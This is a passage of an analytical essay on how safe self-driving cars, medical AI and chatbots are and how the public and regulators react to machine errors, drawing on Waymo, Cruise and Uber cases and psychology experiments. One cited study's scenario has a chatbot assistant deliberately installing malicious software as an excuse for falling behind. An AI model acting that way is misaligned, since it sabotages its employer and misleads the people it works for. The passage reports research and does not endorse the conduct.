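Waymo's results don't show that other companies' cars are safe, because each company has its own software, sensors, streets and rules for deciding when a car is ready. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for the other companies, which had not published enough mileage data, so they could only compare the crashes themselves. They judged the driverless car to be the main contributor in 6 of 41 crashes for Waymo's former rival Cruise, and in 5 of 64 for Waymo. Cruise's larger share hints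 that its cars made more mistakes, but a company with a smaller share could still have more crashes per mile.

A company's safety record may not apply to the next version of its software. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, a software release from August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. The earlier software did not have this problem.

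A cumulative total can easily hide such a fault. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes, and Waymo's overall advantage would fall only from 82.1 to 81.5 per cent. To catch the problem, a regulator would have to examine the new release separately, but 10 million miles are far too few to detect a change in the death rate.

### Medical AI and chatbots

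In medicine, unlike in driving, researchers can assign patients to AI at random. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI helped decide how many should read each scan. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other. This is good evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show how many deaths the AI prevented, since some tumours would never have harmed the patient and others are fatal even with treatment. The difference of 41 is also a net figure. The AI may have led radiologists to miss some cancers that the usual two readers would have found, like the counterfactual misses in Lehner and Yeo's clinic.

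There is much less evidence about chatbots that talk to people in distress. Families have sued Character.AI, an AI companion service, over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A lawsuit can uncover a lot of evidence about one death, including the conversations before it, but it can be very hard to establish what would have happened if the person had never used the chatbot.

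Hardly anyone counts the people chatbots may have saved. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 of them (about 3 per cent) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These students may be mistaken about what helped them, and a survey of current users can't include anyone who died. Counting them as 30 lives saved would be as wrong as counting every death in a lawsuit as one the chatbot caused.

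Chatbots could cause or prevent many deaths among suicidal users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT raised or lowered each person's risk of death by one in 100,000 each week, it would cause or prevent about 600 deaths a year. Nobody has data good enough to show whether it causes or prevents that many deaths, so any claim about whether such systems save more people than they kill is a guess.

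### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying to gather evidence before a system spreads. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

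In the early stages, a doctor considers the same patient as the AI, which allows a direct comparison that crash data cannot provide. When they disagree, the state can see what each would have prescribed and follow up on the result. The comparison is less reliable if doctors tend to approve whatever the AI suggests, so it would be better for them to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

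The number of patients limits what the state can learn. If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. If they still find none after 500 cases, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.6 per cent. But a reaction that harms one patient in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of appearing among the first 500.

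This is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. A system whose errors could kill would need much larger stages. To show with the same confidence that it kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, doctors would have to follow about 30,000 patients and find no deaths that it caused.

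## Experiments and surveys on reactions to machine errors

A driverless fleet with an excellent safety record can still lose passengers after one bad crash. Psychologists have done most of the controlled research on such reactions. They tell some volunteers about a machine's mistake and others about the same mistake made by a person, then compare the answers. They often find algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a human who does no better. Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated it in 2015 with five forecasting experiments, in which participants predicted things like the success of business students. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became much less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when it had outperformed the human, according to *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025).

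### How safe people want the cars to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans about taking rides from companies such as Uber. Half said how much safer a driverless car would have to be than the average driver before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a driverless car that was 10 per cent safer, which is the standard for early release in the RAND model.

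If such cars replaced all driving in the invented country, they would save a net 100 of the 1,000 people who die each year. If they replaced 11 per cent of it, they would save a net 11. People would avoid these cars before anything went wrong, so the loss comes from a smaller S and K and is not part of R.

Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who thought they drove more safely than a given self-driving car were much less willing to ride in it. For a car 50 per cent safer than average, their odds of accepting a ride were less than a quarter of other people's.

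The 66 per cent figure is less absurd than it looks. In the earlier example, where a million reckless drivers cause most of the deaths, each of the other nine million could truthfully say that 56 per cent of deaths would disappear if everyone drove like them. They would also be right to refuse a car only 10 per cent safer than average. A second study tested overconfidence better by asking 896 people what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent, though only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

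In a third study, 1,925 people recruited online wanted, on average, a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd and demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of driverless cars.

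Overconfidence may therefore explain little of why people demand such safe driverless cars, even though the two were correlated in the first two studies. Perhaps people who care a lot about safety both rate their own driving highly and have high standards for everyone else. Distrust of algorithms is better supported as a cause, because Shariff and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer about either a driverless car or a human driver. Some people have the opposite preference, though. In the second study, 19 people would ride in a driverless car that ranked in the bottom 1 per cent for safety, while only one would accept a human driver that bad.

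Shariff and colleagues suspect that promises of safety make later failures harder to forgive. They cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the second vaccine would protect 100 more and harm one, so it is the better choice if more than one in 100 unprotected people would suffer equally serious harm from the disease. The choice resembles the one between ordinary and driverless cars, because the second vaccine would then prevent more harm overall but would itself harm some people.

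### Polls

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car. The share who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, a month after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. Shariff and colleagues note that observers attributed the rise at least partly to that crash and to a fatal one involving a Tesla.

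In later AAA polls, the share of drivers who were afraid was 55 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and about six in ten in 2025, when only 13 per cent said they would trust the cars. The rise between 2022 and 2023 was larger than the one around the Uber crash, though no equally famous death explained it, so it is hard to say how much of the 2018 rise was due to the crash. Any effect of the crash on the public's fear had probably faded within four years. Most poll respondents have never been in a driverless car, and Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers relaxing soon after they get in.

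### From one machine to the rest

After a crash, people may turn against other companies' cars too. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this kind of generalisation in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, using government services as the main example. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

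The table shows the results of five of the studies. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations:

| Participants | Task | Expected error after an AI failure | After a human failure | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 representative Americans | Social security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in technology | Fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
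| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 200 online workers | Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The effect is moderate (d = 0.35) but very consistent. The average person who read about an algorithm expected more errors than about 64 per cent of those who read about a human. People who worked in technology showed the effect too, and scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict who generalised more.

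Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In the study with 502 people, participants rated algorithms as much more alike than people, and this accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference in expected errors. In another study, participants who read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, expected an algorithm to make mistakes about as often as a person. This information should not have removed the difference if participants had simply distrusted algorithms.

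People can reasonably generalise more from a machine's mistake than from a human's. If one driverless car fails to see a cyclist, every car with the same software and sensors may have the same fault, whereas one bad taxi driver is poor evidence about the others. But a fatal fault in a rival's cars is weak evidence about Waymo's. Participants in these experiments wrongly treated separately built systems as copies of each other.

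One assistant's immoral behaviour may likewise affect how people judge other assistants. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), some participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant that had done nothing wrong. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were in general to behave immorally. Among 720 people, reading about the bad behaviour raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

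A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general. The rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while that of humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but people already know much more about humans than about AIs, so one bad assistant should change their opinion of humans less. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

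Dai, Wang and colleagues' *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found, in four experiments, that people generalise more from an AI's errors than from comparable human ones. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a company whose rival has a crash should show that its own cars improve after errors, whereas Longoni and colleagues' explanation implies that it should show its cars are different from the rival's. Both explanations could be partly true, and a company can easily show both things.

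### Who gets the blame

People's views about who is to blame for a crash can influence juries, regulators and customers. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has one driver in control and another who can take over, and either can be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. On a 100-point scale, the gap was about 17 points in the first two studies (786 and 382 participants) but less than 3 points in the largest (2,000 participants).

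People blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. A machine driving alone scored 76 for blame and responsibility, compared with 60 when a human supervisor also failed to act and 49 when the human was driving and the machine was the backup. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will therefore react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars, and that juries will not hold companies to a high enough standard. Too weak a reaction can also lead to deaths, because companies may leave dangerous faults unrepaired if nobody complains.

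Other studies contradict this. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes research in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human when a partly automated car crashed. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across different situations. Studies of other technologies are no more consistent. Studies reviewed by Longoni and colleagues suggest that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, and more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm. Together, these results fit no general rule about whether people blame machines more than humans.

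Franklin and colleagues also found that people assign more blame for mistakes in simple situations than for mistakes in novel or complex ones. This is a problem for driverless cars, which kill some people in situations that a human would have handled easily. A car that drives into a parked fire engine in daylight may cause more anger than one that hits a cyclist in thick fog, even if each crash kills one person.

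People may even blame a driverless car for a crash it did not cause. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, describes experiments in which another driver was at fault. Participants still considered the maker of a driverless car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary one. The driverless car attracted their attention, and they more readily imagined how it could have avoided the collision. In San Francisco, a speeding Tesla hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and someone who reasons this way might ask why the Waymo had not moved out of the way.

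Passengers can also get some of the blame. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that participants in China and South Korea held users of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than passengers in conventional taxis. They expected these users to foresee what might happen, though they did not think the users had more control over the driving. If passengers know that others will blame them for a death, some may drive themselves even if they think driverless cars are safe.

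Officials can also reduce public support for automated cars by putting what people see as too much blame on the human driver. Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, told 1,524 people in China about a crash like Uber's, in which a distracted driver and a faulty system both contributed to a pedestrian's death. Participants chose how to divide the liability and then learned what the authority had decided. They became less willing to buy an automated car if the authority had assigned the human more liability than they had thought right. Assigning the human less made no significant difference. A carmaker that persuades a court to blame the driver may therefore lose customers.

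Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a driverless car had caused them. If judges also award higher damages in court, makers of driverless cars will expect to pay more per crash than makers of ordinary cars. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, such costs can delay or prevent a launch.

### When machines are the normal choice

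Tariq and colleagues suggest that people are partly reacting against whatever is unusual. They told 594 participants about a college that had tested how well it could identify applicants who would fail to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of the 30 such applicants. Some participants read that people normally did this job, and others that algorithms did. They also read that the normal method had been in place for ten years, that 85 per cent of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. In a second study, the researchers told 605 people about a company that checks loudspeakers for defects.

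Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6:

| Who made the mistakes | People are the normal choice | Algorithms are the normal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions algorithm | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Admissions officer | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Loudspeaker algorithm | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Loudspeaker inspector | 4.68 | 4.93 |

The gap between judgements of algorithms and judgements of people shrank by more than half in both studies, mostly because participants judged the people more harshly. They were only slightly more lenient towards the algorithms. If the same is true of driverless cars, a fatal crash caused by one will seem almost as terrible when the cars are common as it does now, but people will judge human drivers who kill more harshly.

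Participants' recommendations for the future changed much more. When people were the normal choice, 11 per cent still recommended the admissions algorithm after its mistakes, while 55 per cent still recommended the officer. When algorithms were the normal choice, 19 per cent recommended the algorithm and 18 per cent the officer. For loudspeakers the preference reversed, with 31 per cent recommending the algorithm after its mistakes and 7 per cent the inspector.

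These results give some support to releasing driverless cars in stages, because an error is less likely to make people abandon a method they regard as normal. However, participants only read that algorithms had been in use for ten years, and did not live through the many crashes and news stories that ten years of real use would include. A trial of a few dozen taxis would also do little to make driverless cars seem normal in the rest of the country.

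### Reducing overreaction

Several of these experiments tested ways to soften people's reactions. Longoni and colleagues found that telling participants that algorithms differ softened reactions, as did human oversight. In a study of 304 people, those who had read about one algorithm's failure rated the likelihood that another would err at 5.39 out of 7. The rating was 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, about the same as when humans made both decisions.

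In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a faulty machine less when it had a human partner. A supervisor who rarely prevents accidents could therefore calm the public but also make it less likely that anyone repairs the car.

Longoni and colleagues also cite research in which seeing mistakes put people off an algorithmic adviser more than a human one, unless the algorithm could learn. This fits Dai and colleagues' explanation and suggests that a company should publish the changes it makes after a crash. Those details would also help the regulator decide whether the cars are safe enough to stay on the road.

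Another approach is to remind people how often humans make mistakes. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which people who first considered the limits of human decisions found AI less problematic. Shariff and colleagues had less success when they told people that most drivers overrate their own driving. The two studies measured different things, but people may find it easier to accept that humans are fallible than to conclude that they should let a machine drive them.

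Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2025) advise firms not to exaggerate what AI can do and to explain to employees why it sometimes makes mistakes. Shariff and colleagues similarly doubt that carmakers should promise to eliminate at least 90 per cent of road deaths, because such promises assume that the cars will prevent nearly every crash involving human error and cause no new kinds of crash. A company that warned the public to expect some deaths could not be accused of breaking its word, but none of these studies shows that such honesty prevents a boycott.

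Most of these methods would calm justified alarm as well as mistaken fears. A company whose cars have faulty brakes could also say that its cars are unlike its rivals' and that human drivers are worse. A utilitarian should favour the methods that give people accurate information, because these are less likely to suppress an outcry that would have saved lives.

### From ratings to deaths

A rating of 5.3 instead of 4.8 cannot be converted into a number of deaths. Estimating R requires knowing how many people stop using the cars, for how long, and what they do instead. Longoni and colleagues came closer by asking participants whether they would apply for public services. In one study, 201 parents and expectant parents rated how unlikely they would be to apply for family benefits if they needed them. The average was 3.97 out of 7 after an algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a human's. But their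 answers had no consequences for them, and a parent who needs the money may apply anyway.

Some experiments measure how machine errors affect people's behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an incentive to use a diagram-drawing AI only when they thought it would help. The AI made errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases, on either easy or hard diagrams. People sensibly used it less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although Franklin and colleagues had found that easy mistakes attract more blame, so condemning a machine and refusing to use it are evidently different reactions. A bad diagram is much less frightening than a crash, and the experiment did not offer a human alternative, so it can't show whether people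 overreact to machines in particular.

Participants in most of these studies also give their answers minutes after reading about a failure, and Manoli and colleagues suggest testing whether the effects last for weeks or months. In the invented country, if a quarter of passengers return to driving for one month, about eight people die as a result. If they stay away for two years, 200 die. Even with a perfect measurement of the first reaction, an estimate of R could therefore be wrong by a factor of 24.

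The experiments also provide little evidence about how governments respond. A two-year ban would lead to 800 more deaths in the invented country, so a 1 per cent chance of one is as bad as a quarter of the passengers staying away for a month. The chance of a ban depends on a small number of officials, who answer to voters and companies and usually have longer to think than someone filling in a survey. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges are the only participants described here whose job is to decide such matters, and they too were responding to invented cases.

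## What followed failures of self-driving cars

Regulators and companies in the United States have responded to several failures of self-driving cars, the best-known of which involved an Uber test car and the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo. The responses ranged from a software update to the end of a company's whole programme, and they were not always directed at the most dangerous system.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

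On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

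The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and had no safety division. A few months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Although it rarely checked the videos of its operators, in under a year it had caught 18 of them breaking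 its rule against using phones. The investigators also mentioned that Arizona's oversight was weak and that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly impaired by drugs.

Herzberg would almost certainly have lived if Uber had not been testing the car. It was circling an 11.2-mile test route without passengers, so it replaced nobody's trip and saved nobody from a crash by a human driver. Uber's test cars had driven about three million miles by then, and human drivers would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of killing anyone over that distance. One death is too few to establish a rate, but together with the NTSB's findings it strongly suggests that the cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones. Taking them off the road caused no deaths directly, though it may have delayed better versions.

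Uber stopped all testing the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 miles an hour and two people in each car. By then it had turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, set up a safety department and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. Uber also simulated the crash with its newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick path on the median that had looked like a place to cross.

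Uber sold the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in December 2020. The division had been losing a lot of money and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business, so the crash was at most one reason for the sale.

Public fear spread further than the official response. In the AAA poll, the overall share of people afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 per cent, and The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* reports that the share among millennials rose from 49 to 64 per cent. In early 2019, 71 per cent of Americans in AAA's poll were still afraid, so the fear outlasted Uber's nine-month pause.

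The crash did little to stop other companies. Toyota and the start-up nuTonomy paused their tests briefly, but in December 2018 Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe. Officials may have reacted too weakly. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still not requiring companies to apply for permission and show how they would manage the risks. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Awad and colleagues had worried about this pattern, in which the human takes most of the blame and the company has less reason to fix the machine.

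### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with critical injuries.

Lehner and Yeo use this crash as their main example of a counterfactual miss, because a human driver would not have dragged her. About a week earlier, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars were mainly at fault in 94 per cent fewer crashes than human ride-hailing drivers. California nonetheless withdrew the company's permits, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later. Lehner and Yeo conclude that one freak accident outweighed a considerable net benefit, and that overall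 safety rates hardly seemed to affect the decision.

Other people think Cruise's conduct after the crash caused the damage. Its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later stated that the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that it then moved again. Officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff knew about the dragging and meant to disclose it by playing the video rather than describing it, but that poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings with officials. The firm didn't find that they had set out to deceive anyone, but it criticised Cruise's leaders and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

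Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal government. It later agreed to pay penalties to three agencies:

| Agency | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report during a federal investigation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |

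These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits cost the company far more.

The timing gives some support to the view that the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because Cruise had concealed information. The DMV let Cruise keep operating after the crash, received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October. But the DMV learned from the video both that Cruise had left something out and that its car had dragged an injured woman along the street. The DMV's stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything at the start.

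The software mistook the collision for a minor side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over. Every Cruise car had the same software, so a similar accident could have happened again. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a repair, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.7 million miles. The fault alone would therefore have added crashes at between 5 and 47 per cent of the human rate. If the cars were otherwise as safe as Cruise claimed, they could still have been safer than human drivers.

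This is a good point in Lehner and Yeo's favour, but it relies on Cruise's own figures, which officials had an obvious reason to doubt. The favourable comparison covered only about a million driverless miles, far too few to draw any conclusions about deaths. The DMV also had doubts before the crash, and in August 2023 it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

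Waymo kept operating after a similar crash in Dallas, a fatal one in which an SUV threw a man into one of its cars. The comparison is weak because the Waymo did not drag the man and Texas has different regulators, but it suggests that an unlucky second impact is not enough to end a company.

The dragging was probably enough to justify stopping the cars for a repair, and the missing information helps explain why Cruise never got its California driverless permits back. Neither fully explains why General Motors decided in December 2024 to stop funding robotaxis. The company cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The suspension had made both problems worse, since Cruise lost over a year while Waymo was expanding.

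The reaction was directed almost entirely at Cruise. California left Waymo's permits alone. In AAA's poll in early 2024, 66 per cent of people said they were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, compared with 68 per cent a year earlier, before the crash. Participants in Longoni and colleagues' research expected one agency's algorithm to repeat another's mistakes, but California's officials evidently distinguished between the two companies.

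It is unclear whether the Cruise robotaxis taken off the road were dangerous or beneficial. In either case, few lives were directly at stake. If Cruise had driven 10 million miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would have killed about 0.1 people per year. A larger loss is possible if robotaxis spread more slowly with one fewer company building them, but nobody has measured this effect.

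### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

In an October 2025 interview, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made her remark about society accepting a death potentially caused by a robot. According to Streetsblog USA, she added that Waymo talks about when, not whether, its cars will be in fatal crashes, and plans for them. The plan apparently includes taking cars off the road for more tests.

Streetsblog USA took this as an example of utilitarian reasoning, but Mawakana was predicting how people will react, not judging how they should. Her prediction is still untested, because the records do not establish that a Waymo has caused a death. People have so far reacted to less serious failures.

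That autumn, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat that lived in a corner shop, and another hit a small dog. After the cat's death, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for local voters to be able to keep driverless cars out. Human drivers often kill cats without prompting similar proposals.

On 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, so cars stood in the road with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers honked and squeezed past. A city supervisor called for a hearing.

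In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) defends the cars. He points out that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without a crash or an injury, and that those that stopped were designed to ask when in doubt. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and these deaths make no news. Slotkin argues that people accept them as a consequence of travel while demanding machines that never fail, and that this double standard kills people by slowing the spread of safer cars. He thinks drivers compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves.

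This is right about the news, but the comparison exaggerates how many lives are at stake for now. The 115 deaths come from about nine billion miles of driving nationwide. Waymo's cars drive perhaps 200 million miles a year, and human drivers would kill about two people over that distance. Even a year-long ban on all of Waymo's cars would directly cause at most about two deaths. The tens of thousands of lives that Slotkin hopes to save each year depend on the cars spreading across the country, so his argument needs evidence that complaints like those after the power cut will delay this by years.

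Cars that stop in the road are also a reasonable concern, even if they hit nobody. Maxwell mentions that Austin city leaders said Waymos obstructed the emergency response to a mass shooting in March 2026. After an earthquake, hundreds of stalled cars could delay many ambulances at once. People can ask Waymo to solve this problem without demanding perfection.

Several other failures in 2026 led to investigations or recalls, which for these cars usually means a software update. The table draws on Maxwell, the NTSB, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026):

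| When | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | A car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries | Two federal investigations |
| By May | Cars drove onto flooded roads | Recall of nearly 4,000 cars and limits on driving in severe weather |
| May | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Waymo suspended freeway rides in four areas and issued a recall in June |
| November | Regulators found that cars had kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software repair | Federal inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars |
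| November | A car went wrong at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, and there was a collision | Recall, with the repair already complete |

In November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November. The DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into places where people were working, despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

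Waymo then paused freeway rides in the other places that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the second such halt of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The company also recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It was still working on a repair for the freeway fault when it announced the recall.

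A car that enters a closed freeway lane at speed could kill several workers, and Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the fault. Slotkin might still call the ban another demand for perfection, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these freeway closures. Of the official responses to these companies, the ban comes closest to removing only the dangerous part of a beneficial system. It did not affect Waymo's service on city streets, where there is strong evidence that the service prevents injuries. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, so they cannot show whether the freeway service was saving lives.

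The school bus and freeway cases also make it harder to assume that an outcry will save lives by forcing a repair. Alarm over air bags coincided with a long fall in the deaths they caused, but both of Waymo's faults persisted after the company announced a solution.

Meanwhile, Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars at the end of 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. Waymo had opened its taxis to the public in 10 cities by early 2026 and was operating in 15 by November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Legislators did little to slow it down. California began allowing police to cite the companies behind driverless cars, but an Arizona proposal to make the companies report near misses failed to advance.

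### Why three cases cannot give the probability of a backlash

In the example based on RAND's figures, early release was the better policy if the chance of a permanent backlash was below about 47 per cent. It is tempting to estimate that chance by counting what happened to Uber, Cruise and Waymo. The answer depends on what counts as a backlash, and the range of uncertainty is huge even if the three were a random sample:

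| What counts as a backlash | Cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officials restricted the company | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| The company's programme later ended | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Officials banned the whole industry | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

The last row is the closest to what the model needs, and its interval includes values well above and well below 47 per cent.

The three cases are also far from a random sample. They are famous largely because officials and companies reacted so strongly, and a list of famous failures leaves out those that people ignored. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have died in many crashes without the government banning it. Adding ten such crashes to the list would reduce the share of failures after which officials restricted the company from 100 per cent to 23 per cent. A proper estimate would need a full list of failures, compiled without regard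 to what happened next.

The cases also influenced one another. Waymo could learn from Cruise's dealings with the DMV, and the same department later decided how to handle Waymo's freeway driving. Uber and General Motors also had commercial reasons for leaving the business, so the end of their programmes should not be attributed to backlash alone.

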